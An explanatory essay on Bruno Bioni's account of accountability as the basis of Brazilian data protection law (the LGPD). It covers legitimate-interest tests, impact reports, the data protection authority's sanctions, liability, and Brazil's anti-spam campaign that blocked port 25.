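# Bruno Bioni on accountability as the basis of data and AI regulation

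## What accountability means and how it entered Brazilian data protection law

In data protection law, accountability is an organisation's duty to justify its decisions about personal data to others who can question those decisions and impose consequences. Bruno Bioni, a Brazilian legal scholar, treats this duty as the basis of data protection regulation and has brought the idea into proposals for regulating artificial intelligence in Brazil.

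Bioni completed a master's degree in 2016 and a doctorate in 2021 at the University of São Paulo, according to the research foundation FAPESP's profile, *Bruno Ricardo Bioni*. His master's dissertation became a book on consent, published in 2019, according to the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva's preface to Bioni's collected essays, *Proteção de dados* (2022). His doctoral work led to *Regulação e proteção de dados pessoais* (2022), subtitled "the principle of accountability". Bioni also directs Data Privacy Brasil with Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli. The organisation combines a school and a civil association, and does both training and public-interest research, according to its *Entrelinhas* (2024). Bioni sat on the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence and represents civil society on the National Data Protection Council, according to his biography in Tech Policy Press'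 *Bruno Bioni*.

### Why consent was not enough

Data protection laws have long relied on consent, which allows an organisation to use a person's data if the person agrees. Consent is supposed to secure what lawyers call informational self-determination, a person's control over the flow of data about them. Bioni's first book is largely an argument that consent fails to do this. Mecabô (2021), in *Proteção de dados pessoais*, a review of that book, sets out two grounds for the argument. The first is bounded rationality. People cannot absorb, remember and process everything relevant to the choice, and they give more weight to the service they want now than to a possible later loss of privacy. The second is unequal power, because a person who dislikes the terms can usually only go without the service.

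Bioni supported the argument with surveys. In one, 69% of respondents were willing to let internet providers collect their data in return for a one-dollar discount. In another, nearly 70% did not know that they had consented to join a mailing list for advertising. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, since people can fully understand the deal and still accept so little for their data. The second is better evidence because people who do not know they have consented have not made much of a choice.

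People never encounter some uses of their data. In a 2019 interview, printed in the same issue of a Brazilian internet-policy bulletin as Mendes's *Proteção de dados pessoais*, Bioni gave the example of a bank that builds behavioural profiles of its customers to spot fraudulent transactions. Asking for permission may be inadvisable in this case, and honest customers benefit from the profiling and can reasonably expect it. Online advertising is a less comfortable case because many companies track the same visitor at once and together build a precise profile that the visitor has little means of seeing.

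The remedies in Bioni's first book focused mostly on the individual. He proposed privacy-enhancing technologies such as encryption, limits that no consent could waive, and more weight for people's legitimate expectations. But the individual does not make every decision. The bank, for example, decides which behaviour looks suspicious and how long to keep the profile. The second book is about how the law should govern such decisions.

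Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, saw the same shift in the newest data protection laws. She wrote that effective protection requires both wider individual control and responsibility along the whole chain of organisations that handle the data, because those organisations are better placed to adopt technical and organisational safeguards.

### The LGPD and the duty to demonstrate

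Brazil's general data protection law, Law 13.709 of 2018, is known by its Portuguese initials, LGPD. Before it, Brazil had only what Mendes calls a patchwork of sectoral rules, in statutes on consumer protection, credit records, access to public information and the internet. The LGPD covers both the public and private sectors, with exceptions for matters such as journalism and public security.

The law distinguishes controllers, which decide how and why to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. Bioni's example of a processor is a cloud company that stores data. Any use of data must follow ten principles and have at least one legal basis. Consent had been the only basis in the sectoral laws, and by Bioni's count the LGPD added nine more. The most flexible of the nine is legitimate interest, which the bank can rely on to build its fraud profiles.

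Accountability is the last of the ten principles in Article 6 of the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018). Item X, in the Câmara dos Deputados' text, calls it "responsabilização e prestação de contas", roughly "taking responsibility and rendering accounts". An organisation must show that it has adopted effective measures that can prove its compliance with data protection rules, and that those measures work.

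Many Brazilian pharmacies give a discount to customers who supply their taxpayer number. In the same 2019 bulletin, Joana Varon, director of the digital rights group Coding Rights, pointed out that the list of medicines attached to that number can reveal a good deal about a person's health, and that a health insurer could use it to set prices. If a pharmacy chain promises to delete old purchase records, under article 6, X it also needs a deletion procedure, evidence that it follows the procedure, and evidence that the records are actually deleted. Bioni said in his interview that an organisation that claims to use data responsibly must document the process so that it can demonstrate compliance later. He said the main document for this purpose was the data protection impact report, which maps the data an organisation handles, the legal basis for each use and the steps taken to comply.

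Article 6, X leaves a good deal open. It names no audience for the demonstration and prescribes no form for it.

One obvious audience is the ANPD, the national data protection authority, but Brazil was slow to set it up. According to a presentation by the ANPD's president (Ortunho Junior, 2025), the law that created it dates from July 2019, and its board was appointed in November 2020. The gap mattered in May 2020, when the Supreme Federal Court suspended an executive order that obliged telephone companies to give customers' identifying data to the national statistics institute. Cueva writes that the justices found defects in how the order dealt with purpose, security and the amount of data collected, and thought the missing authority made these defects worse. The ANPD has since gained standing. Its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado* records that it became a regulatory agency in September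 2025 and that Congress confirmed the change in February 2026. *Decreto nº 12.881* (2026) lists supervising data processing and imposing sanctions among the agency's powers.

### Four ways to regulate the same pharmacy

How much an organisation has to justify depends on how much the law lets it decide. Lawyers distinguish several styles of regulation by how much discretion they allow. The example for each is how long the pharmacy chain may keep its customers' purchase records.

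Under command and control, the state sets detailed rules. A statute might order every pharmacy to delete the records after twelve months, and inspectors would fine any chain that kept them longer. The chain would have nothing to decide on this point and little to explain beyond whether it obeyed.

Under self-regulation, the industry is responsible for making and enforcing its own rules, without state involvement. For example, the pharmacies' trade association writes a rule on data retention and disciplines members that break it.

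Co-regulation divides the work between them. The association might draft a code, the ANPD would amend and approve it, and both could then act against a chain that ignored it.

Meta-regulation is the regulation of self-regulation. The law requires each chain to study the risks to its customers, choose its own period and suitable safeguards, and record its reasons. The ANPD then examines how the chain reached its decision and whether its controls work. Two chains might lawfully choose different periods.

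Actual laws mix these styles. The LGPD contains direct commands, such as the controller's duty to appoint a data protection officer, and also provides for codes of good practice. Bioni still classifies data protection laws as meta-regulation and proposes accountability as the remedy for that style's typical defect.

### Responsible practice: the United States in 1973

Bioni opens the 2022 book with history, from which he draws three meanings of accountability. He links each to something policymakers valued: responsible practices, the movement of data between different legal systems, and organisations' autonomy.

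Responsible practice comes from the Fair Information Practice Principles, which an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set out in 1973. The committee, under the computer scientist Willis Ware, heard more than 100 witnesses. Some of its members began by expecting technical devices, above all access controls, to prevent trouble. They ended by recommending duties for organisations. HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* proposed a federal code for all automated personal data systems, on five principles:

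- No record-keeping system may be secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop the use of their data for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend the record.
- Organisations must ensure that data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

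The word "accountability" appears in none of the five. Bioni bases his reading on the requirements that accompany them, and the text supports it. Each organisation would name one person immediately responsible for the system. It would train its staff in the safeguards, log every access to and use of the data, and set penalties for any employee who helped to punish a whistleblower. It would publish a description of each system every year. Before starting or enlarging a system, it would give notice early enough for the people affected to comment. People could also contest whether the organisation needed to keep their data.

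"Responsible practice" is, if anything, too mild a name for this. The committee also wanted civil and criminal penalties, injunctions, and a right for individuals to sue, alone or as a class, for damages that could include punitive damages. These were recommendations for a statute and had no legal force, but they already included a duty to explain oneself to outsiders and penalties for failing to comply.

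### A bridge between legal systems: the OECD

By 1980, about half the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had passed privacy laws or were about to. Governments feared that differences between these laws would interrupt the flow of data across borders and disrupt industries such as banking and insurance. The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) offered common principles to "harmonise" national laws while keeping data moving. Like the American proposals, they were not binding.

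Accountability is the last of the eight basic principles and is only one sentence long. It makes the controller answerable for carrying out the measures that put the other seven into practice. Bioni calls the concept lean and chameleon-like, and its brevity does leave room for most legal traditions. According to an explanatory memorandum of the same year, quoted in OECD (2023), the controller decides about the data and benefits from the processing, so it must answer for the processing even when a contractor does the work. The contractor may have to answer too. Legal sanctions or a code of conduct could back the duty.

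According to Bioni, such a limited principle could not remove the friction between national laws. The purpose of accountability later shifted from making those laws alike to helping different laws work together, which he calls interoperability. The two versions of the guidelines support his account. The 1980 preface refers to harmonising legislation, while the revision, OECD (2013), refers to "interoperability among privacy frameworks" and devotes a separate part to accountability.

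That part requires each controller to run a privacy management programme. The programme must fit the scale and sensitivity of the controller's operations, be based on risk assessment, include internal oversight and be updated as monitoring reveals problems. The controller must be ready to demonstrate the programme, in particular when a privacy authority asks, and must report significant security breaches.

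Two further paragraphs of the revised OECD guidelines apply accountability to international data transfers. Under the first, a controller remains accountable for data under its control wherever the data are. Under the second, a country should not restrict transfers to another country if sufficient safeguards exist, including measures the controller has put in place. Under the 1980 text, transfers had depended mainly on whether the receiving country observed the guidelines. After 2013, a company's own safeguards, together with effective enforcement, could help make up for a gap in that country's law, so the quality of the company's internal controls became relevant to international trade.

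Article 6, X of the LGPD belongs to this later family. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 likewise makes the controller responsible for compliance and for being able to demonstrate it. The Brazilian article also requires proof that the compliance measures are effective.

### Room to decide: the drafts of the LGPD

Bioni finds the third meaning, the Brazilian one, by comparing successive versions of the LGPD, whose development from 2010 to 2018 he also follows in the later edition of his book on consent, *Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2021). An earlier "principle of responsibility" became "responsabilização e prestação de contas", which in his view also reversed the logic of civil liability. At the same time, the drafts delegated more and more decisions to controllers and processors. In Bioni's account, accountability emerged tied to that delegation and came to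 mean discretion and self-organisation. He also connects it with two incentives: a wider choice of mechanisms for sending data abroad, and penalties that vary with conduct. He records a tension in the drafting over how to create a state authority with "teeth" but less discretion.

The enacted law fits this description. A controller chooses which legal basis to rely on and judges which security measures are adequate. It can send data to a country without adequate protection if it offers and proves its own guarantees, for example in contract clauses, much as the OECD's 2013 text envisaged. When the ANPD sets a penalty, it must consider whether the organisation has demonstrably adopted internal procedures for handling data safely, and whether it has good-practice and governance policies, so a serious programme counts in the organisation's favour.

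The three meanings favour different groups. The American committee was chiefly concerned with citizens whose information was held in government and company files, while the OECD was chiefly concerned with states that wanted both privacy and trade. The third meaning, discretion, primarily favours the organisation. It may also benefit others, since a hospital and a pharmacy do not need identical rules, but customers have no obvious reason to welcome it for its own sake.

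For example, a bank that relies on legitimate interest to profile customers for fraud must weigh its own interest against their rights and freedoms, and article 37 of the LGPD requires it to keep a record of the processing. The bank does this weighing itself and needs no outside approval of the result before it starts profiling.

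## Why organisations with discretion must justify their decisions

The ANPD could hardly do this weighing for the bank. It does not know which transactions the bank's software treats as suspicious or how often the software is wrong, and it would need to learn the same things about every hospital, shop and employer in the country. Bioni bases his case for accountability on this information asymmetry. In his view, data protection never left much room for command and control, and organisations that handle data have always had a great deal of discretion.

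### From the regulator's ignorance to the organisation's duty

A regulator can set rules for how organisations reach a decision even when it cannot prescribe the right one. The LGPD, for example, requires an organisation to have a legitimate, specific and explicit purpose for processing personal data and to tell people what it is, but does not list the permitted purposes. The organisation is the first to judge whether its purpose meets that standard and how much data the purpose needs. Bioni describes data protection as an eminently procedural field of law.

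The bank's discretion gives it power over its customers. If it makes its fraud software too sensitive, it will block the cards of honest customers, who had no part in the decision and may never learn the reason for it. In *O Legítimo Interesse na LGPD*, a study of the legal basis the bank relies on, Bioni, Rielli and Kitayama (2021) describe this discretion as a vote of confidence. The organisation is the first to judge whether its own interest is legitimate, and in return it must account for that judgement. The study calls the discretion a bonus and the special record-keeping the burden that comes with it.

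Itabaiana and Pimenta, in *Proteção de Dados Pessoais no Setor Financeiro*, an article accepted in December 2025, describe the same bargain: the LGPD presumes an organisation's good faith as long as the organisation accounts for what it does. They draw on the economic theory of agency, in which one party promises to act for another, their interests diverge, and regular accounts help to manage the conflict. The comparison overstates the customer's power, because shareholders can dismiss a manager, while a bank's customers did not appoint its fraud team and cannot remove it.

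The history of legitimate interest supports Bioni's view that discretion and accountability were introduced together. The first draft of the LGPD, in 2010, treated consent as the rule and did not mention legitimate interest. According to Bioni and colleagues, legitimate interest first appeared as an equal to consent in a Senate text of July 2015. A public consultation that year drew more than 1,800 contributions. Telephone companies and business associations wanted the new basis, partly because consumers were tired of consent requests, while research groups feared a "blank cheque" for companies. Under the compromise, which came mainly from academics, companies got the new legal basis and article 10 of the LGPD set conditions for using it.

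The argument is weakest at its first step. The ANPD may not understand a bank's fraud model, but it needs no inside knowledge to see the harm in pharmacies selling purchase histories to health insurers. Ignorance of the details is a better reason to leave those details to the organisation than to let it decide whether to use the data at all. The LGPD already rules out some such decisions. Silva and Martins point out in *Interesse e Legitimidade* that legitimate interest covers only data that are not sensitive, so a company cannot use it to process medical records, however good its reasons. But Bioni's argument requires only that wherever the law leaves a decision to an organisation, for whatever reason, the organisation must account for it.

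Bioni calls accountability the "vaccine" for the "pathology" of meta-regulation. The pathology is most plausibly the danger, built into any law that relies on an organisation's own controls, that the organisation will design them to suit itself. The metaphor also fits because he describes accountability as a precaution that works before any harm occurs, and gives liability for damage a secondary role. He also asks what the right dose is, and answers that the duty should grow with the organisation's discretion. The comparison fails in one respect, because an account, unlike a vaccine, stops working when nobody is paying attention.

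### From individual control to co-deliberation

Under a consent rule, one person says yes or no before processing starts. Bioni wants to move from this kind of self-determination to what he calls co-deliberation. There, an organisation gives its reasons for using data, other people contest them, and in this way the two sides shape how the data is used.

Bioni and colleagues gave an earlier version of the idea in their 2021 study. They write that self-determination under legitimate interest is "deferred", meaning that both the individual and the wider public can speak up while the processing is going on. They emphasise the public because abusive uses of data can discriminate against a whole section of the population by race, gender or income. Suppose the bank's software blocks cards more often in poor neighbourhoods. A single customer sees only one blocked card, and refusing the processing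 would not help anyone else. A consumer association could find the pattern by comparing many complaints, then press the bank to change the software for everyone.

Sombra (2019) also pairs consent with accountability. In an example from Itabaiana and Pimenta, someone posts a photograph of their bedroom on Instagram. The platform may use it to select advertisements without asking if the person can reasonably expect this, but it must give them enough information to decide whether to keep posting. That leaves them with much the same choice as consent does, to accept the terms or leave. Co-deliberation is more ambitious because people could get the practice changed and keep using the service.

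Article 18 of the LGPD lets a person object to processing that does not rest on consent only if the organisation has broken the law. Bioni works around this limit by connecting the objection to article 10, which protects people's legitimate expectations. On his reading, if a person objects that a use of data defeats those expectations and the organisation carries on, it has broken the law and the right to object applies. He and his co-authors accept exceptions, such as an employer keeping a record of a worker's misconduct against the worker's wishes. The reading is reasonable, but it depends on a contestable link between the two articles, and the organisation still rules on the objection first.

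### Who owes an account

Article 6, X refers to "the agent" in the singular, which suggests that it means only the controller. Bioni proposes more broadly that anyone with the power to decide about the flow of data should have to account for their decisions, and that those with more discretion should give a fuller account.

The rule applies to processors because they rarely just follow orders. A cloud company, for example, chooses its own security measures, and most of its clients could not tell it how to do so. The text of the LGPD supports Bioni's reading, since article 37 requires both controllers and processors to keep records, and the duty to build protection into a product from the design stage falls on "agents" in the plural. The LGPD lets a controller process data in a third party's legitimate interest, for instance when a court shares case files with a graduate student, but article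 10 mentions only the controller's interest. Bioni and colleagues also apply the article's conditions to third parties' interests, reasoning that the legal basis can be abused whoever invokes it.

A certifier or industry association may affect more people than any one controller does, even though it handles none of the data itself. A certifier can approve the safeguards under which a company sends data abroad, and an association can write a code of conduct that settles a question for a whole industry. The ANPD must also justify its decisions, because it interprets the law's vague terms and sets penalties. The LGPD requires it to consult the public before it issues regulations and to account for its activities and plans. Data Privacy Brasil (2024) wanted the National Data Protection Council, the advisory body on which Bioni sits, to be accountable too, and called for transparency measures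 and less concentration of power in the council's president.

Small businesses are a harder case for the rule. The LGPD allows the ANPD to simplify their duties, and Bioni and colleagues accept that this could mean a lighter legitimate-interest test or no written test at all. But a start-up with five employees can have as much discretion as a bank over what to do with a million people's location data. Bioni and colleagues do say that any lighter regime must take account of risk as well as size.

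### A shop reuses its purchase records

One of the 26 hypothetical cases in the 2021 study shows what the duty involves. A company has a register of customers from its physical shops, with their names, mobile numbers, email addresses and purchases. It collected these data to register purchases, but now wants to sort customers by what they bought in the past year and email them matching offers. It relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis.

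Bioni and colleagues derive a four-stage test from article 10. The first stage, legitimacy, requires the shop to have a lawful purpose and a concrete situation in mind. Emailing offers to existing customers meets this requirement, but keeping the register in case it proves useful some day does not. An election campaign that emailed people without their consent would fail at this stage, because Brazilian electoral rules require consent for campaign emails.

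The second stage is necessity. Article 10 allows the shop to use only the data strictly necessary for its purpose, so it must ask whether it could get the same result less intrusively and whether another legal basis would fit better. In the study's assessment, the shop should question whether it needs customers' full names.

The third step is balancing, in which the shop weighs its interest against the customers' rights and legitimate expectations. The customers would probably not feel betrayed or alarmed by this use of their data, because they have bought from the shop before and an offer would hardly surprise them.

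The last stage is safeguards. Every email has an unsubscribe button. The study recommends that the shop also tell customers which data it holds, where they came from and why it is using them. Bioni and colleagues describe this stage as a chance for customers, and organisations that represent them, to respond, a little like the right of defence in a trial. The shop should keep a written record of all four stages. Because Article 37 requires records of processing "especially" when it relies on legitimate interest, Bioni and colleagues conclude that the test is compulsory.

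The statute does not mention a test or number any stages. The British data protection regulator divides its version of the test into three stages, and the European regulators' former working party used four. Reis Júnior (2023), in *O teste de ponderação 4.0 da lei geral de proteção de dados*, also reads the law as imposing a test, with more requirements than the legal philosopher Robert Alexy's balancing method. The additional requirements do not determine how much weight each consideration deserves. Necessity is especially open to interpretation in advertising. In another of the study's cases, an agency that tracks people across websites finds no clear minimum of data, because more data generally makes targeting more accurate.

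The ANPD had issued no guidance on these points when the study appeared. It later opened a consultation on its own preliminary study. Bioni's organisation responded with *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil* (Mendonça, Martins and Santos, 2023), which has a separate section on transparency, records and accountability.

An impact report is more demanding. Under article 38, the ANPD may order a controller to prepare one, and the report must include the controller's analysis of its own safeguards. Article 10 also allows the ANPD to request a report when a controller relies on legitimate interest. Both articles protect commercial and industrial secrets.

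Bioni and colleagues think the shop need not write a report before anybody asks for one, unless the processing carries a high risk. They argue that the risk of the activity should trigger a report, whatever its legal basis, and that requiring one for every use of legitimate interest would "vulgarise" the instrument. Google, which has an obvious stake in how Brazil interprets legitimate interest, was the sole funder of this phase of their research. Their conclusion suits companies, though their proposal to make the four-stage test compulsory does not.

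In their view, a simple mailing list would probably not need a report, but that could change if the shop bought data from other companies and built detailed profiles. If the shop were a pharmacy, legitimate interest would not cover any data about its customers' health. The pharmacy chain in the study, however, uses its sales records only to manage stock. Its system keeps the product, price and time of each sale and removes the information that directly identifies the buyer.

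Bioni describes the impact report as an account that is still "open" with regard to the discretion to decide what counts as a risk. Unless the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, steps in, an organisation judges how risky its own plan is and so decides whether to write the report that would examine that risk.

### The paperwork objection

A company that writes its own test and assesses its own risks may produce excellent documentation without changing its behaviour. The American legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman made this criticism of privacy compliance in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), arguing that training sessions, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection. His explanation draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on employment discrimination law. Companies respond to a vague law by setting up internal procedures, and courts and regulators come to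 accept those procedures as proof of compliance, so the companies largely define what the law requires of them.

The LGPD is open to the same process, since a company is the first to interpret "legitimate interest", "strictly necessary" and "high risk". Even the 2021 study shows how that process might begin. The shop's plan passes partly because the shop made significant efforts to follow and document the stages of the test. Those efforts show diligence, but they have no bearing on whether customers' interests outweigh the shop's.

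The study's fully worked example has a similar problem. An association that matches jobseekers with vacancies wants to send employers the applicants' names, contact details, education and work history. It decides not to rely on consent, partly because getting valid consent from the many people already registered would be difficult. On fundamental rights, it states without evidence that the sharing violates no right directly and harms nobody, although the sharing could harm an applicant whose current employer is among the recipients.

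In another case, a large technology company plans to merge the data from its search engine, email, browser and maps. The plan fails the test because the company cannot justify needing all the data for every purpose and gives users no effective way to object. But Bioni and colleagues made that judgment as outsiders with nothing to lose, and a company assessing its own plan has good reason to be more lenient.

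Itabaiana and Pimenta are more optimistic, arguing that processing records, impact reports, legitimate-interest tests and data protection officers make companies' technical and commercial choices auditable. They deduce this from statutes and legal literature and don't examine what companies do. Waldman could fully accept their conclusion, because companies' choices can be auditable even if nobody audits them for years.

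Limiting impact reports to high-risk processing would reduce paperwork, but it would not answer Waldman's main point. The best reply Bioni's position allows, though he does not state it himself, is that a file nobody can contest is not yet an account, so Waldman has described what happens when accountability is missing. Under article 6, X, the shop would have to show that people who unsubscribe stop receiving emails. Bioni and colleagues also suggest that companies should have to publish their legitimate-interest tests, as the jobs association does, so that customers and the groups that represent them can dispute the reasoning.

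This argument supports the principle better than it supports the LGPD, which does not expressly require a company to publish its test and lets the ANPD decide whether to ask for an impact report. In 2024, Data Privacy Brasil still listed implementing impact reports among the remaining tasks.

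## Who judges the account and what can follow

Article 6, X of the LGPD does not specify to whom an organisation must demonstrate its compliance. Bioni proposes a public forum, made up of the people and bodies to whom an organisation owes its account and who may judge it. In his book, he divides this forum into two levels. The "micro" forum includes the person whose data are involved and what he calls the bureaucracy of data protection, meaning the ANPD and other regulators. The "macro" forum includes privacy advocates, collective legal action, the National Data Protection Council and the market.

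Brazilian law gives these judges very unequal powers.

| Who judges | What they can demand | What they can do about a poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | Access to their data, corrections, and a review of decisions that software made alone | Complain to the ANPD or a consumer body, or sue for damages |
| The ANPD | Information, records and impact reports | Order corrections, impose fines, publicise the breach, suspend or ban the processing |
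| Other regulators | Whatever the laws of their own sector allow | Apply their own sanctions |
| Privacy advocates | Nothing by right, though they can ask in public | Name and shame the organisation |
| Prosecutors, public defenders and associations | Evidence, through the courts | Bring a collective claim |
| The National Data Protection Council | Nothing from an individual company | Advise the ANPD |
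| Customers | A copy of their data to take to a competitor | Leave |

If a bank's fraud software blocks a customer's card, she can ask the bank under article 20 of the LGPD to review the decision and explain the criteria behind it. The bank may withhold what it considers a trade secret, in which case the ANPD may audit the software for discrimination. Bioni describes the individual's judging of an account as a dialogue rather than an end point, in keeping with his idea of co-deliberation. The customer can start that dialogue, but if the bank answers badly, she needs someone else to continue it.

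In the macro forum, an association can sue on behalf of all affected customers. Publicity is quicker than a lawsuit, but works best on companies that depend on their reputation. The market is probably the least reliable judge, because customers cannot punish a pharmacy chain for selling their purchase histories if they never learn of the sale.

### Persuasion first, heavier sanctions later

The ANPD has the widest powers of any of these judges. It is now a regulatory agency, which gives it autonomy over its decisions and finances, and gives its directors fixed terms.

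Bioni explains the state's part in the dialogue with the theory of responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. A regulator begins with advice and warnings, moves on to fines if a company does not respond, and keeps the power to shut down the few that still refuse. Persuasion takes few resources, and it works better when the company knows that penalties will follow if it refuses. If the ANPD discovered that a pharmacy chain had kept the old records it promised to delete, it could first set a deadline for deleting them. If the chain missed the deadline, the ANPD could fine it up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infraction, and could later suspend its use of the data.

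Article 52, § 6 of the LGPD makes this sequence compulsory only for the three heaviest sanctions: partial suspension of a database, suspension of the processing, and a partial or total ban on processing activities. The ANPD may impose these only after it has imposed a lesser sanction in the same case, such as a fine, publication of the breach, or the blocking or deletion of the data. If another regulator can also punish the controller, the ANPD must hear that regulator first. A warning does not count as a lesser sanction, and § 6 does not require the ANPD to warn anyone before fining them.

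Bioni reads the rule as a heuristic that the ANPD can override. This reading is appealing in an emergency, such as an app publishing its users' HIV status, when a fine would do little for the people exposed and a sensible regulator would want to stop the processing first. But the word "only" in the rule leaves little room for exceptions, and any company facing suspension would cite it in court. The ANPD would be safer blocking the data, which is itself one of the lesser sanctions and needs no earlier fine.

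Rewards for good conduct, or "normas premiais", also have a role in the book. The LGPD's clearest reward is the discount on penalties for organisations with good internal procedures. Bioni wants more than this. In Data Privacy Brasil's *Recondução ao CNPD 2024-2026* (2024), his programme for a second term on the National Data Protection Council, he writes that tools such as impact reports could make people less vulnerable and reward socially responsible corporate practices. He does not say what the reward would be. A discount on penalties does not motivate a company that expects no penalty. The discount could also make Waldman's paperwork problem worse if the ANPD gave credit for well-kept files without checking what the company did.

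### Liability once harm has occurred

Because Bioni prefers prevention, he gives civil liability, the duty to compensate victims, a secondary role. Bioni and Dias had examined that duty two years earlier in *Responsabilidade civil na proteção de dados pessoais* (2020), and their findings only partly fit this ranking.

Under fault-based liability, a victim wins only if the defendant behaved wrongly, while under strict liability it is enough that the defendant caused the harm. The first draft of the LGPD called data processing a risky activity, and a Senate bill made organisations strictly liable. Later drafts moved towards fault-based liability, which Congress adopted despite wide criticism. Bioni, one of the critics, had argued for strict liability during the public debate on the bill, when he was a researcher at the University of São Paulo.

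Bioni and Dias treat the accountability principle as one sign that the fault-based model won, because it opens the organisation's conduct to judgement. They see impact reports as another sign, because a law that links these reports to high-risk processing does not treat all processing as dangerous.

Yet they also find that the LGPD makes it hard for an organisation to escape liability. Suppose a leak exposes a pharmacy's records and a fraudster uses them against a customer. On their reading of article 43, the law presumes that the pharmacy did the processing and broke the rules unless it proves otherwise. The customer must still show that some processing took place, that she suffered harm, and that the processing caused it. A judge can shift even these burdens to the pharmacy, leaving her with nothing to prove, if her claim is plausible, if she lacks the means to prove it, or if proving it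 would be too burdensome for her.

The standard of conduct is also demanding. Under Article 44, processing must be as secure as a person may expect, given the risks and the techniques available at the time. Bioni and Dias judge this by the legitimate expectations of an average person, which change over time. Users of messaging apps can now expect end-to-end encryption, but probably could not have done so before Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. Risk depends more on the activity than on the company's size. In one of their examples, a start-up with five staff that uses AI to diagnose cancer from hospital data creates more risk than a large supermarket chain without a loyalty programme. They conclude that liability under the LGPD depends on fault but comes close to strict liability in its effects.

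Bioni and Dias note that Article 6, X, which requires proof of effectiveness, could oblige an organisation to achieve a result, whereas the articles on security and good practice seem to require only suitable efforts. They do not resolve the ambiguity.

The book and the article agree that accountability connects to liability through records, which an organisation makes beforehand and later uses as evidence when it has to rebut the presumption that it broke the law. Liability is secondary in that it comes later, but it may still be the stronger incentive. A company that doubts the ANPD will ever ask for its files still has a good reason to keep them if it may have to defend itself before a judge. This incentive would weaken if courts became so strict that diligence almost never excused anyone, because good records would be of little use as a defence.

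### The campaign against spam

The book's case study is Brazil's campaign against email spam. Bioni draws on semi-structured interviews and documents, and treats the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) as the public forum. Created in 1995, CGI.br brings together government, business, civil society and the academic and technical communities. *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil* (Souza and Monteiro, 2017) covers the same campaign in detail, also using interviews with participants. Neither account is fully independent of CGI.br. CGI.br published Souza and Monteiro's account, and Bioni is a former legal adviser to the committee, according to the biography in his *Nota Pública do conselheiro Bruno Brioni [sic] sobre o CNPD 2021-2023* (2023).

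In 2009, Brazil topped the Composite Blocking List's ranking of countries that sent the most spam, and the foreign press called it the king of spam. Some foreign networks rejected email from whole blocks of Brazilian addresses.

CERT.br, the computer security team that CGI.br maintains, suspected that the spam came from elsewhere. The existing figures came from companies that sold anti-virus and anti-spam software, so sceptics distrusted them. In 2006 CERT.br therefore began to collect its own figures, using ten decoy computers that imitated badly protected home machines. Volunteers, half of them CGI.br board members, plugged the decoys into ordinary home connections from five internet providers, which did not know about the experiment. Spammers who found a decoy received signals that their messages were going out, but the decoy stored the messages and delivered none.

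In 466 days the decoys caught about 525 million emails. Cristine Hoepers of CERT.br said that 99% of the connections came from abroad, and that some 90% of the messages were in Chinese and addressed to foreign recipients. Foreign spammers were using infected Brazilian computers as relays.

However spammers got into a computer, they were trying to reach port 25, the channel that mail servers use to pass messages to one another. Home users do not need it because they can send email to their provider through port 587, which requires a password. The remedy was to move users to port 587 and then block port 25 on home connections, as some operators abroad had already done.

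CERT.br's engineers underestimated how hard it would be to get the telephone operators to block the port. Because spam was wasting the operators' own bandwidth, the engineers thought half a dozen meetings with the operators' technical staff would be enough. But the operators did not know which email services their customers used, and feared that a sudden block would leave some customers unable to send messages. Email providers did not want to move their users until the operators committed to the block, and the operators would not block the port until the users had moved. The operators' lawyers worried about customer contracts, lawsuits and penalties from Anatel, the telecoms regulator.

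Bioni calls the evidence of spam's side effects a "checkmate" against the operators, but the general block came about five years after CGI.br publicised early results from the decoys in July 2007. By then, in Bioni's account, senior executives and lawyers had replaced the technicians in the discussions.

CGI.br and its partners worked through the objections. Its anti-spam group read the operators' contracts and found that they allowed the block if the operators told customers about it. In 2010 Anatel backed the plan, on the understanding that operators would close the port once email providers had moved 90% of their users. Operators and email services still feared the consumer authorities, so the Ministry of Justice's consumer protection department, the DPDC, joined the talks in 2011. In a technical note, it concluded that the block would help far more consumers than it inconvenienced, and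 that anyone with a legitimate need for port 25 should be able to keep it.

Anatel and the DPDC were useful mainly because they reassured the companies, and that assurance worked much like a reward for cooperating. Bioni places Anatel's role between "legal comfort" and the "sword", and calls the DPDC's contribution a "preventive habeas corpus", meaning protection against punishment that has not yet happened.

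The operators closed the port over about a year under a cooperation agreement, which Henrique Faulhaber, who led the anti-spam group, dated to 2012. By 2013 Brazil had fallen from first to 25th on the Composite Blocking List. Faulhaber recalled watching the country drop week by week as the operators acted, so the block is a likely cause. But a country's rank also depends on what happens in other countries, and Hoepers said that the flow of spam kept moving elsewhere. The ranking also doesn't measure how much spam Brazilians received.

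### How far the spam case generalises

The campaign is a good example of accountability as Bioni understands it. The operators had to give reasons for leaving the port open, and others tested and answered those reasons. He believes the case offers "exportable" lessons, but several of its features made success easier than it would be in most disputes over personal data.

The operators had little to lose, since blocking the port saved them bandwidth and the foreign spammers who profited from the abuse had no part in the discussions. A company that sells customer profiles, by contrast, would have to give up income. The same anti-spam group faced a problem closer to this one when direct marketers strongly resisted the email marketing regulation it was drafting. The group stopped trying to define spam and worked with the industry on a code for legitimate marketing, which the industry's own association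 would enforce. Souza and Monteiro report no measured effect of the code.

Evidence was also unusually easy to get. Ten decoys on home connections exposed the abuse without any help from the operators. An outsider would find it much harder to show that a bank's software blocks honest customers more often in poor neighbourhoods, because the bank holds most of the relevant data.

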